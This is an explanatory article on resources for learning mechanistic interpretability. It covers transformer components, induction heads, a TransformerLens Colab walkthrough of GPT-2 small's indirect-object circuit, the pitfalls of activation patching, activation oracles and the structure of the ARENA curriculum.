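# Tutorials, Notebooks and Curricula for Learning Mechanistic Interpretability

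## What mechanistic interpretability asks of a newcomer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, through its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the numbers it computes for a particular input). Developers design a network's training, but they do not write the procedure that the trained network follows, and in almost all cases they do not understand it either (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers also use the term more loosely. In *Mechanistic?* (2024), Saphra and Wiegreffe counted four meanings, from the strictest, which requires a claim about cause and effect inside the network, to the loosest,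 which covers all interpretability research. The definition above is close to their "broad technical" meaning, which includes any study of a model's internals.

If a document mentions someone with the unusual name Marlow Fenwick, and the name Marlow comes up again a page later, a language model will usually predict "Fenwick" next. It can do this even if the two names never appeared together in its training data. Elhage and colleagues traced this ability, in very small models, to components they named induction heads. A reader needs to know what the model is made of to understand what an induction head does.

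### The parts of a transformer

A transformer is the network design behind current language models. It receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A lookup table turns each token into a vector. The model then keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, at each token position. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. The stream does no processing of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. Each vector may contain hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one.

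Each layer holds several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. One set of its weights scores how relevant each earlier position is, and a separate set determines what the head copies from those positions and in what form it adds the copy to the current position. An MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a wider row of neurons, typically four times the stream's dimension, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Elhage and colleagues left MLPs out of most of their 2021 analysis because they had had much less success understanding them, and they called this omission a major weakness.

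After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function turns those scores into probabilities. Because heads and MLPs only ever add to the stream, the logits split into a sum. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified:

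$$\text{logits} = xW_U + \sum_{\text{heads}} h\,W_U + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m\,W_U$$

Here $x$ is the starting vector of the last token, $h$ and $m$ are what each head and each MLP adds at that position, and $W_U$ is the final matrix. A researcher can therefore measure how far a single head directly raised or lowered the score of the right answer. But real models rescale the stream before each layer and before the final matrix, and the sum holds only if one treats that rescaling as fixed.

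Elhage and colleagues built up to the induction head from the simplest models they could make. A transformer with no layers uses only the current token, so the best it can learn is which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". One layer of attention adds a dependence on a single earlier token. If A appeared earlier and the current token is B, the model can shift the odds on C. But these adjustments are in effect entries in a fixed table, which has no entry for an unfamiliar name like Marlow Fenwick.

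In a model with two layers, a head in the first layer can record, at each position, which token came just before. A head in the second layer then scores earlier positions by whether that record matches the current token. The position after the first "Marlow" matches, so the head copies the token there, "Fenwick". A single layer cannot do this, because the record of the neighbouring token is not yet in the stream when its heads compute their scores. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

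This result is satisfying but partial. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some researchers want a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, one would still have to explain how the model recognises a repeating pattern and how it gets from attending to the right token to predicting it. The models were also tiny, whereas GPT-3, the large model of the time, has 96 layers, with MLPs throughout.

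### Five terms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) equated features with directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer. Their clearest examples were neurons in an image-recognition network that each respond to curves of one orientation.

They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. In work on language models, the word more often means a small set of model parts that together carry out one behaviour, such as the two heads above.

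Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference between the features. It is the leading explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to express activations as a combination of a few features from a large set, in the hope of undoing superposition. Anthropic published its first paper on applying an SAE to a language model, a one-layer transformer, in October 2023, according to the index of its *Transformer Circuits Thread*.

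A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to test whether they carry particular information, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to intervene, for example by activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another and observing the effect on the output.

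### Five barriers to entry

To do mechanistic interpretability rather than just read about it, a newcomer needs background knowledge, working code, enough computing power, a problem of manageable size, and feedback from someone who knows the field. Different teaching materials help with different needs, and newcomers can easily mistake progress on one for progress on all of them.

Neel Nanda, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote a guide to the prerequisites with Smith. They say newcomers need linear algebra, basic probability, the chain rule from calculus, Python, and PyTorch, the standard software library for neural networks. Newcomers should know linear algebra well enough to see a matrix as a map between spaces and a choice of axes as a convenience. In their view, the biggest difference from ordinary machine learning is that one has to know every part of the transformer,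 whereas elsewhere a practitioner can often treat the model as a black box. As a test, they suggest coding and training a tiny GPT-2 from scratch. They think people wildly overestimate the skills required. That may be true of people who already have a quantitative degree, but for anyone else the linear algebra alone is a lot of work. Reading guides, glossaries, videos and exercise courses help newcomers build this background. One such course is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which offers a free curriculum online and an in-person course in London.

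Code is a barrier because ordinary software for running a language model returns the output, while an interpretability researcher needs to see and change the numbers the model computes along the way. Colab notebooks address this directly. They combine text with runnable code, open in a browser and run on Google's computers. *Useful starting code for interpretability*, a list of such notebooks, recommends that a beginner copy one, run it unmodified and then start tweaking it. Software goes out of date faster than a linear algebra course, and the list predicts that it will stay acceptably current only until about late 2024.

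The largest models will not fit on a single computer, but small ones run comfortably in a free Colab session. Nanda wrote in the documentation for TransformerLens, his open-source library for reading and changing the activations of language models, that lots of important open problems need no more than that. He had an interest in promoting the library, and which problems count as important is a matter of judgment. Better hardware also does not give beginners access to models whose weights are private. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), for example, investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose weights Anthropic has not released. Notebooks built on small public models, and exercises on toy models (very small networks trained on artificial tasks), reduce the computing power a beginner needs but do not provide access to such models.

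It is hard for a newcomer to find a problem of the right size. In a topic description for a 2021 call for research proposals from the funder Open Philanthropy, Olah described the aspirational goal of fully reverse engineering a modern network. The closest anyone had come was to account for about 30% of the neurons in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. That goal is too large for a first project, and Olah suggested starting with single features and circuits, but a beginner cannot easily tell in advance which of them can be worked out in a few weeks. Nanda warned in *200 COP in MI*, his sequence of concrete open problems, that the space of possible circuits is extremely large and that a researcher who finds one must still verify it. Lists like his, and hackathons that supply starter code with each problem, are meant to give learners problems already chosen for them.

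Lack of feedback is the barrier that written material does least to remove. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the description. A wrong description triggers no error message, and the code still produces a plot that looks like evidence. To validate theirs, Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments that their curve detectors detect curves. They tested the neurons on synthetic images, rotated photographs until one detector stopped firing and the next started, and set the weights by hand according to their explanation to see whether the result behaved like the original. Deciding how many such checks a claim needs takes judgement, which most people learn from someone who criticises their work. Exercises with solutions and replications of published results help where the answer is already known.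 For an open question, a learner needs a mentor, or at least the staff of an in-person course or the judges of a hackathon. Language models now offer a substitute of uncertain quality.

### Before 2022

Before it had tutorials on language models, the field had teaching material on vision models. Between March 2020 and April 2021, the online journal Distill published the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1 and similar networks. InceptionV1 has around 10,000 neurons, which the organisers thought was few enough for a group to study one by one. The organisers seem to have thought about newcomers. The natural unit of publication was a short paper on one circuit or a small family of features, and discussion took place in an open Slack channel, where anyone who did not know where to begin could ask for a small project.

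Several articles came with notebooks. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) provided notebooks for *Visualizing Weights* in both TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main software libraries of the time. The TensorFlow version used Lucid, a tool for visualising what vision networks respond to. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates Lucid's code repository to January 2018. Google released Lucid with Colab notebooks and, in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, promised readers that they could run the code by clicking a button, with no setup. One-click interpretability notebooks therefore existed several years before the wave of tutorials that began in 2022.

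These notebooks were not always easy to find. A reader who was reproducing Circuits results commented under the Alignment Forum copy of Olah's topic description that finding them had taken longer than expected. Searching the *Visualizing Weights* page for "colab" turned up nothing because the buttons were labelled "notebook". Other newcomers preferred to build their own. *CNN feature visualization in 50 lines of code* was written by a participant in the AGI Safety Fundamentals reading programme around October 2021, who knew about Lucid but rewrote its central technique from scratch to understand it.

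Newcomers had much less help with language models, at least if they arrived through the Circuits work. Academic researchers in natural language processing had been analysing such models since about 2016, but in a largely separate community. Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on 22 December 2021. According to the company's index, it came with a set of exercises and some videos, described there as very rough informal talks. These covered background knowledge, but outsiders got only a description of the code. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explained the tool that Anthropic's team used for essentially all its interpretability research. Garcon names many points inside a model, and a researcher can attach a small function to any of them to save the activation there, or to replace it, say with zero, and see what changes. The program was only about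 1,000 lines long, but it depended heavily on Anthropic's model code and computing infrastructure, and the invitation to get in touch about building something similar was addressed to people at other machine-learning laboratories. An independent learner with a small model could write equivalent code by hand in a notebook, and some did, each starting from scratch. Anthropic was more open by May 2025, when it released a library for tracing the steps behind a model's output, along with a public demonstration notebook, in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*.

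Nanda closed the gap after leaving Anthropic. He tried independent research, found the open-source tools for examining a model's internals extremely frustrating, and wrote his own, borrowing the core features from Garcon's interface. The repository dates from August 2022, and the library was called EasyTransformer before it became TransformerLens. Two lines of code load GPT-2 small, a language model of about 120 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, and return its logits and internal activations. The library and model are more useful for teaching together than separately, because a tutorial only works if the reader's computer does what the author's did. GPT-2 small has the same public weights for everyone and fits in a free Colab session, and TransformerLens gives author and reader the same name for each part of the model. An author can therefore point to a particular head in a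 particular layer and expect the reader to see the same attention pattern, and an exercise can have a correct answer for the learner to check against.

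## How a Colab walkthrough takes a learner through one analysis

Given the words "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small tends to continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification, because the model has to name the indirect object (who receives the bag) rather than the subject (who gives it). In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained most of this behaviour with a circuit of 26 attention heads. TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a Colab notebook in which Nanda searches for the same circuit in 40 short cells of code, openly favouring speed over rigour. In TransformerLens' *Tutorials*, a page listing the library's notebooks, he calls this notebook probably the best place to start after the main introductory demo, and he encourages readers to use its code in their own projects.

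### Setting up the task

The learner picks a GPU from a Colab menu and runs the first cell, which installs the library and a package for drawing attention patterns. A later command downloads GPT-2 small and rearranges its weights to make the internals easier to analyse without changing the output.

Nanda then checks that the model can do the task. On a sentence about a bottle of milk, it gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%. For the analysis, he writes eight prompts, using each of four sentence frames twice, once with each name as the giver. Every name is a single token and every prompt has 15 tokens, so the code can always find the answer at the same position. This takes some care because names differ in token length, and Nanda describes tokens as one of the most annoying parts of reverse engineering a language model.

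One more command runs the model on all eight prompts and returns its logits and a cache of its internal activations. Every later step reads from this cache or changes part of it.

To score the model, Nanda uses the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 3.55 over the eight prompts and ranges from 1.72 to 5.77. A difference of 3.5 makes the right name about 33 times as probable as the wrong one. Subtracting the logits cancels out anything that raises both equally. This is useful because much of the model's computation here doesn't distinguish John from Mary, such as the part that makes a name more likely than "the" or "her". Swapping the names in each frame also removes the effect of GPT-2 small's bias towards "John" over "Mary", which is about one logit whatever the sentence.

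Before running any experiments, Nanda asks the learner to guess how a transformer might do this. Counting names from the last token is hard, because a head that puts 0.3 of its attention on each of two Johns retrieves the same information as a head that puts 0.6 on one. It should be easier to detect the repetition at the second "John" and pass that information to later tokens. Nanda gives two ways the model might then use it, and acknowledges that he already knows which is correct: an MLP might delete "John" from a list of candidate names, or an attention head might avoid "John" and copy only "Mary".

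### Attributing the answer to layers and heads

Direct logit attribution measures how much each part of the model adds to the final score. It works because the residual stream is a sum. The final vector at the last position is $r = \sum_c c$, where $c$ runs over the starting vector and the outputs of the heads and MLPs.

The model does not turn $r$ into logits straight away. It first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a scale $\sigma(r)$ that measures how spread out its entries are, and then applies learned weights and a learned bias. The rearrangement at loading time has already dealt with the mean and moved the learned weights into the final matrix. The bias cancels across each pair of swapped prompts. Let $d$ be the final matrix's column for "Mary" minus its column for "John". Averaged over the pairs, the logit difference is then the average of

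$$\frac{r\cdot d}{\sigma(r)}=\sum_c \frac{c\cdot d}{\sigma(r)}$$

with $d$ always pointing from the wrong name to the right one. Each term on the right is the direct contribution of one part.

The approximation is to hold $\sigma(r)$ fixed at the value the model computed on each prompt. The terms then add up exactly, and one cell confirms this by printing 3.552 for both the calculated and the original logit difference. But a term does not measure the effect of removing the corresponding part of the model, because removing it would also change the scale and every later part that reads its output.

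Nanda applies this to the stream after each layer and finds that the model cannot distinguish the names until about layer 7. Attention layer 9 supplies almost all of the final score, and layers 10 and 11 reduce it. MLPs contribute almost nothing directly. Only a few of the model's 144 heads matter much. L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero) contributes 2.99 and L9H6 also helps a lot, while L10H7 and L11H10 push strongly towards the wrong name. All four attend from the last token to "Mary". This supports the idea that heads copy the name they attend to, but it doesn't explain how they come to attend to "Mary" rather than "John".

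### Patching one run into another

Direct attribution covers only the parts of the model that write straight to the output. TransformerLens users study earlier parts with activation patching, which Nanda builds from scratch in the notebook. He takes a clean prompt, in which John gives the bag and the answer is "Mary", and a corrupted prompt, in which Mary gives the bag and the answer is "John". He runs the model on the corrupted prompt but overwrites one activation with its value from the clean run. If this shifts the model's prediction back towards "Mary", that activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts.

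The score for each patch is

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}$$

where each entry is a logit difference, always measured as the clean prompt's right answer minus its wrong one. In an invented example, the clean run gives 3.5, the corrupted run gives −3.5, and patching one head gives 0.7. The score is (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 0.6, so the patch restores 60% of the lost performance. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery. A negative score means that the patch made matters worse. In the real notebook, the corrupted value is exactly the mirror image of the clean one, at −3.55, because the corrupted prompts are the same eight sentences matched with the opposite answers.

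Nanda starts with large pieces and moves to smaller ones. Patching the residual stream at each layer and position shows that the relevant information sits on the second "John" in the early layers and moves to the last token around layers 7 and 8. Patching whole layers shows that attention matters and that most MLPs do not. The first MLP is an exception, but he thinks this result is misleading and that the layer acts as an extension of the table that turns tokens into vectors, though he says his evidence is only suggestive.

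When Nanda patches heads one at a time, ten stand out. He then patches each head's attention pattern, which determines where it reads from, separately from its value vectors, which determine what it reads. The attention pattern matters for the early heads (L3H0, L5H5 and L6H9) and the late heads (L9H9, L10H7 and L11H10), while the values matter for the middle heads (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10). This suggests that early heads detect that "John" has appeared before, middle heads carry that information to the last token, and late heads use it to avoid "John" and copy "Mary".

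The attention patterns mostly fit, but two of the early heads attend to the word after the first "John" instead of to "John". Nanda confirms that these are induction heads by running the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated once, where they attend from each repeated token to the token that followed its first occurrence. He does not know why the model would use such a complicated mechanism to detect a repeated name. His best guess is that the heads already existed for another purpose.

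### The notebook against the published circuit

Wang and colleagues used 15 sentence templates and found an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 examples, almost the same as the notebook's. They sorted their 26 heads into seven roles. The last column below shows the number of heads Nanda picks out by direct attribution or patching.

| Role | What the heads do | Heads in the circuit of Wang and colleagues | Heads found in the notebook |
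|---|---|---:|---:|
| Previous-token | Record which token came just before | 2 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token | Attend from the second "John" to the first | 3 | 1 |
| Induction | Detect the repetition by way of the word after the first "John" | 4 | 2 |
| S-inhibition | Steer the late heads away from "John" | 4 | 4 |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name mover | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score | 2 | 2 |
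| Backup name mover | Take over when name movers are missing | 8 | 0 |

Finding 11 of the 26 heads is a good result for so little code, and the 11 include most of the heads with large effects. The abstract for *Interpretability in the Wild* on ML Anthology gives a total of 28 heads instead of 26. Nanda warns that patching identifies the parts of a circuit without showing how they connect. He uses the heads' positions and attention patterns to infer the chain from early to middle to late heads.

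Wang and colleagues tested the connections with path patching, which changes one head's output only along the routes to a chosen receiver and holds the other heads at their original values. When they patched the paths from the four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries (the part of a head that determines what it looks for), the name movers paid less attention to "Mary" and more to "John". To test whether name movers copy names, they fed one name at a time through the heads' weights. The same name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

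The notebook also doesn't show whether the middle heads carry the name to avoid or the position to avoid, because Nanda's corrupted prompts reverse both at once. Wang and colleagues built sentences that reverse one without the other and patched the S-inhibition heads with activations from them. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.77 when only the name was wrong, and to −0.99 when only the position was wrong. Position therefore matters more, which a learner could not have discovered from the notebook's eight prompts.

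Nanda doesn't test the circuit as a whole, but Wang and colleagues did. They replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output on sentences containing three unrelated names, and the circuit alone kept 87% of the model's performance. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model to see whether both got worse by similar amounts. They did for randomly chosen sets of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets that left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit and the model, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so the circuit is probably incomplete. It also leaves out the MLPs, although removing every MLP after the first layer leaves the model unable to do the task.

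The explanation led to one correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, a second mention of Mary should cause more errors. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of this without knowing the circuit.

### Backup heads and the trouble with deletion

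Near the end of the notebook, Nanda tests whether head L9H9 matters by setting its output to zero at the last token. The head contributed 2.99 directly, so the logit difference should drop from 3.55 to about 0.57, but it drops only to 2.92. Other heads have changed what they do. L10H7 now reduces the logit difference by less than before, which adds about 1, and L10H10, a backup name mover, adds about 0.8. Nanda considers whether the final normalisation is scaling everything up, but the scale changes by only about 4%. He leaves the rest of the explanation as an exercise.

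Wang and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale: when they removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy, but they did not test this. A learner who relied on deletion would conclude that the heads most directly responsible for the answer hardly matter.

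Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such redundancy to an OR gate, where either of two inputs is enough. Breaking one input in a clean run changes nothing, because the other still works. Restoring either input in a corrupted run brings the answer back, so patching from clean to corrupted, as the notebook does, finds both inputs. With an AND gate, which needs both inputs, breaking either one in a clean run ruins the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does nothing.

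Restoring and deleting an activation therefore support different claims. A high score in the notebook means that restoring an activation was enough to recover some of the answer, but not that the model needs that activation. Deleting it gives evidence about whether the model needs it, though backup heads distort the result by compensating. They rarely compensate in full. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup heads made up for about 70% of what was lost, leaving a visible effect. In the notebook, the rest of the model makes up for about four fifths.

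Zero is also a debatable replacement value. Later parts of a model may depend on a head's usual output as a constant, and setting the output to zero removes that constant too. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zeros and switched to averages. Nanda mentions the problem in the notebook but uses zero because it is easy.

### How much the choices matter

Nanda has already chosen the prompts, the corruption and the metric before a learner runs the patching cells. Zhang and Nanda tested several such choices on the same circuit in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), averaging over 500 prompts. They counted a head as found if the effect of patching it was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

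The results depended heavily on which name was corrupted. The notebook changes the repeated name, so that Mary, not John, gives the bag. With this corruption and logit difference as the metric, Zhang and Nanda found only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every technique they tried found all three. They attribute this to the corruptions tracing different information. Changing the repeated name reveals where the model tracks which name is the indirect object, while changing the first two names reveals where it processes the names themselves. The notebook fits this pattern, since its ten strongest heads by patching include only one name mover, L9H9. Nanda knew about L9H6 only from direct attribution.

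The choice of metric can also hide heads. When Zhang and Nanda scored patches by the probability of the right name instead of the logit difference, they missed one of the two negative name movers. The right name's probability was already only about 0.03 in the corrupted run, and a probability, unlike a logit, can't fall below zero, so a head that lowers it could barely change the score.

They also tried corrupting prompts by adding random noise to a name's vector, which other researchers had done to study factual recall. Noise appears to disrupt the model's processing as well as remove the information. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. With swapped names, they kept working normally and attended to the other person. With noise, they split their attention, 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other, and one early head that normally helps the model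 detect duplicates even seemed to hurt performance.

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped names over noise and the logit difference over probability. The notebook uses both, so most of its defaults hold up well. Its main weakness is that it includes code for only one corruption, though Nanda advises learners in an aside to try several. Heimersheim and Nanda list some alternatives. Replacing the repeated "John" with "Alice" shows which parts of the model respond to any name appearing twice. Reversing the order of the first two names and making Mary the giver keeps the indirect object in the same place and changes only its identity. They suggest narrow changes like these while exploring and a much wider range of prompts when confirming a finished explanation.

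How well the model does the task depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-2 small preferred the indirect object to the subject 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives its accuracy as 79.7%. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, so the model can succeed on their test even if its top prediction is "the". A learner who sees only logit differences will not notice those cases.

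### What the format saves and where it breaks

A Colab notebook saves the learner from installing software, finding hardware and writing code to save activations. It also makes debugging easier, because the code already runs and the saved page shows what each cell should print. If the learner changes one thing and the result looks strange, that change is probably the cause. A beginner starting from an empty file could spend days fixing bugs without learning anything about transformers. However, relying heavily on one shared model, GPT-2 small, has drawbacks.

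The same convenience lets people finish without learning much. Someone can press "run" 40 times and look at every plot without ever making a prediction. The notebook has a few open exercises, but no cell checks the answers, whereas ARENA covers the same circuit in exercises. The result is also easy to look up. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 answer that describes the main roles in the circuit and refers to TransformerLens tutorials, though it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. Reproducing the circuit therefore shows that someone can use the tools, but not that they can find a circuit nobody has described.

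Errors in the text can also go uncorrected for a long time. Nanda writes that deleting L9H9 leaves a logit difference of 2.99, while the cell below prints 2.92, and he once writes L5H0 where he means L5H5. An attentive learner will catch both, but a beginner may assume they have misunderstood something.

Software changes are a bigger problem, because a notebook depends on packages that other people keep updating. StefanHex, who wrote a similar tutorial, told learners to install TransformerLens directly from its code repository. A reader later pointed out that a simpler command now worked, and another posted a modified version because the original kept running out of memory on Colab. In *Breaking issue with Jupyter notebook `!pip install pybamm`*, a forum thread about an unrelated Python package, a teacher describes a notebook that stopped working for students during a live course. The teacher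 traced the fault to Colab itself and moved the class to another service. These anecdotes don't show how often notebooks fail, but they show that a notebook can stop working even when its author hasn't changed it.

Nanda's notebook probably won't run on the next major version of TransformerLens, because it loads GPT-2 small through a part of the library called HookedTransformer. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a replacement, TransformerBridge, in April. Larson, who had become the library's main maintainer that February, wrote that old code would keep running throughout version 3 but that he intended to remove HookedTransformer in version 4.

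Updating the loading command alone would not be enough. The old loader rearranged the weights by default, which is why the attribution formula above could leave out the mean and the learned weights of the final normalisation. According to the TransformerLens migration guide, the new loader leaves the weights as they are unless the user adds a second command. A learner who missed this could get wrong attributions with no error message. They should be able to catch the mistake in the cell that compares the calculated logit difference with the original, provided they know why the two numbers have to match.

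### Notebooks for activation oracles

More recent methods fit the same format but are harder to check. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called oracles, to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in English. In one example, a model plays the word game Taboo and has to get the user to guess "tree" without saying it. Given that model's activations, the oracle identifies both the goal and the secret word.

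A demo notebook for this method can keep Nanda's opening steps, in which the learner loads a model, runs a prompt and saves the activations. The learner then types a question instead of plotting a heat map. This is much easier for a beginner, who doesn't need to know what a value vector is. But the learner no longer sees the intermediate numbers, such as the two values of 3.552, that would show whether something had gone wrong.

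A fluent answer may not be about the model's hidden state. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem called text inversion, in which an oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activations and answers from that text alone. In the Taboo example, if the conversation contains hints about leaves and branches, an oracle could recover the hints and guess "tree" as a human player would. A good notebook would therefore include a cell that gives the same question and the plain text to an ordinary language model, so the learner can see whether the activations added anything.

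## The ARENA curriculum and how its exercises teach

ARENA's exercises on the indirect object identification circuit require learners to write much of the code themselves, while Nanda's notebook on the same circuit can be finished without writing any. *How ARENA Course Material Gets Made* (McDougall, 2024) describes how Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, made these exercises. He worked through Nanda's notebook, reproduced the main results of Wang and colleagues, and turned the functions he had written along the way into problems.

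### From a bootcamp to a free curriculum

ARENA grew out of the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and a self-study deep learning curriculum by the AI alignment researcher Jacob Hilton. O'Rourke and McDougall named both as ARENA's basis in their report on its second course, which ran for six weeks in the summer of 2023. Like MLAB, the course put exercises ahead of reading. Several of the sections on transformers also draw on Nanda's notebooks.

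People can work through the free exercises alone or take the in-person course at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for people who work on AI safety. ARENA describes the course as a four-to-five-week bootcamp, because the first week, on neural networks, is optional. The other weeks cover interpretability, reinforcement learning (training a model with rewards), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and a final project. On a typical day, participants hear a lecture in the morning and then write code in pairs. If they get stuck, they can use Slack to call over a teaching assistant.

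Few people get this help. ARENA received 571 applications for its summer 2026 course, and 26 people finished. Everyone else has only the written material, which works for some of them. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes how one self-taught learner completed the interpretability exercise in Hilton's curriculum in about eight hours, spending most of that time on ARENA's material. But people who give up rarely write about it. James Hindmarch, who leads the in-person programme, acknowledged in a discussion under *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* that people generally struggle to get through the exercises alone. In *deco's quick takes*, another learner thought that having a more experienced partner show them an unfamiliar concept was worth twice as much as struggling alone.

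### The interpretability chapter

The chapter has four main parts. McDougall recommends building a transformer first. The introduction to interpretability helps with some of the later sets, but learners can otherwise take them in any order.

| Part | What the learner works on | Added in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Transformers from Scratch | Building a transformer, training it and generating text with it | |
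| 1.2 Intro to Mech Interp | TransformerLens, attention patterns and induction heads | |
| 1.3 Probing & Representations | What information activations hold, including the features found by single SAEs | Linear probes, activation oracles |
| 1.4 Circuits | How parts of a model work together | Attribution graphs |

The additions in the last column are part of what ARENA calls the biggest expansion of its material so far. McDougall announced it at the end of February 2026, along with a new website that can draw up a weekly and daily study plan. He also added a separate chapter, Alignment Science, with five sets of exercises on misbehaviour in language models and how to investigate it. Each new set takes one to two days.

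The activation oracle exercises closely follow the published demo notebook, but McDougall made two additions. Learners write their own function to run the oracle, starting from the base model and the small set of extra weights that turns it into an oracle. This shows them how another model's activations get into the prompt, which they wouldn't see if they only typed questions. They also use an oracle to look for differences between a model and a version of it trained to misbehave.

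An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model's features influence one another, and ultimately the output, on a particular prompt. Learners first build one from scratch, writing code to measure each connection by calculating how much a small change in one feature would change the next, and then code to prune the graph. They then use circuit-tracer, a library that does this for them. This order makes sense because libraries can hide important details. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that participants in 2023 had wanted a deeper understanding of two other topics for this reason, as the exercises relied on existing libraries.

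McDougall split the very long set of exercises on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two. Section 1.3 now covers using a single SAE. Section 1.4 covers how features in one SAE affect features in another, along with attribution graphs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. A learner can now learn what an SAE feature is without also having to learn circuit tracing.

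### The parts of an exercise

An exercise opens with a short explanation of one idea, followed by an unfinished function. The learner gets the function's name, its input and output types, and a note on what it should do, and writes the code inside. An automatic test then checks the result. Learners who get stuck can read hints or the solution, which McDougall annotates heavily to explain the code.

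Most of these parts come from his own attempt to reproduce the research. The explanations begin as notes to himself, and anything that held him up for a while is likely to become a hint. He also tries to make each exercise test only one idea. When he wrote the exercises on indirect object identification, he found many versions of path patching, some of them complicated, so he starts learners on the simplest, which changes only the direct route from one part of the model to the final residual stream.

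The exercises on function vectors follow the same principle. A function vector is an activation vector that carries a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, from one prompt to another. Learners first extract the vector from one run of the model, then insert it into a second run, and finally rewrite their code to do both at once. McDougall had been confused by that last step himself and drew a diagram to work it out. The exercises now include a tidied version.

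He likes each section to end with a satisfying result, such as a plot or some text from a model, instead of just a passed test. This is sensible for people studying in their spare time, but it also affects what he teaches. He decided against exercises on causal tracing, a form of activation patching, mainly because few people were still working on it. He also thought learners would find it unsatisfying because, like a lot of research, it requires carefully following an exact procedure and contains few new ideas.

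The tests give learners some of the feedback that an ordinary notebook lacks. If a function is wrong, the learner finds out within seconds. But a test checks only the code, so a learner can pass it and still misunderstand what the resulting plot shows about the model.

### Finding induction heads with random tokens

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. In part 1.2, learners find these heads by giving a model a sequence of random tokens, repeated once, and measuring where each head attends.

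The tokens are random because ordinary text contains too many other clues. *How to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* illustrates the behaviour with "Her name was Alex Hart. When Alex", which a model is likely to continue with "Hart", but the model might also have learned that "Hart" is a common surname. In a repeated random sequence, nothing helps the model predict the first copy, and it can predict the second only by looking back at the first. Its predictions should therefore improve sharply once the repetition begins. If they do not, there is little point in looking for induction heads.

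Suppose the sequence has five tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | lamp | river | seven | cloud | fork | lamp | river | seven | cloud | fork |

At position 7, the current token is the second "river" and the model has to predict "seven". The first "river" is five places back, at position 2, but the head should attend to the token after it, which is four places back, at position 3. If each copy of the sequence has $n$ tokens, then throughout the second copy, the earlier occurrence of the current token is $n$ places back and the token that followed it is $n-1$ places back. At position 10, for example, the head should attend to position 6, because "lamp" followed the first "fork".

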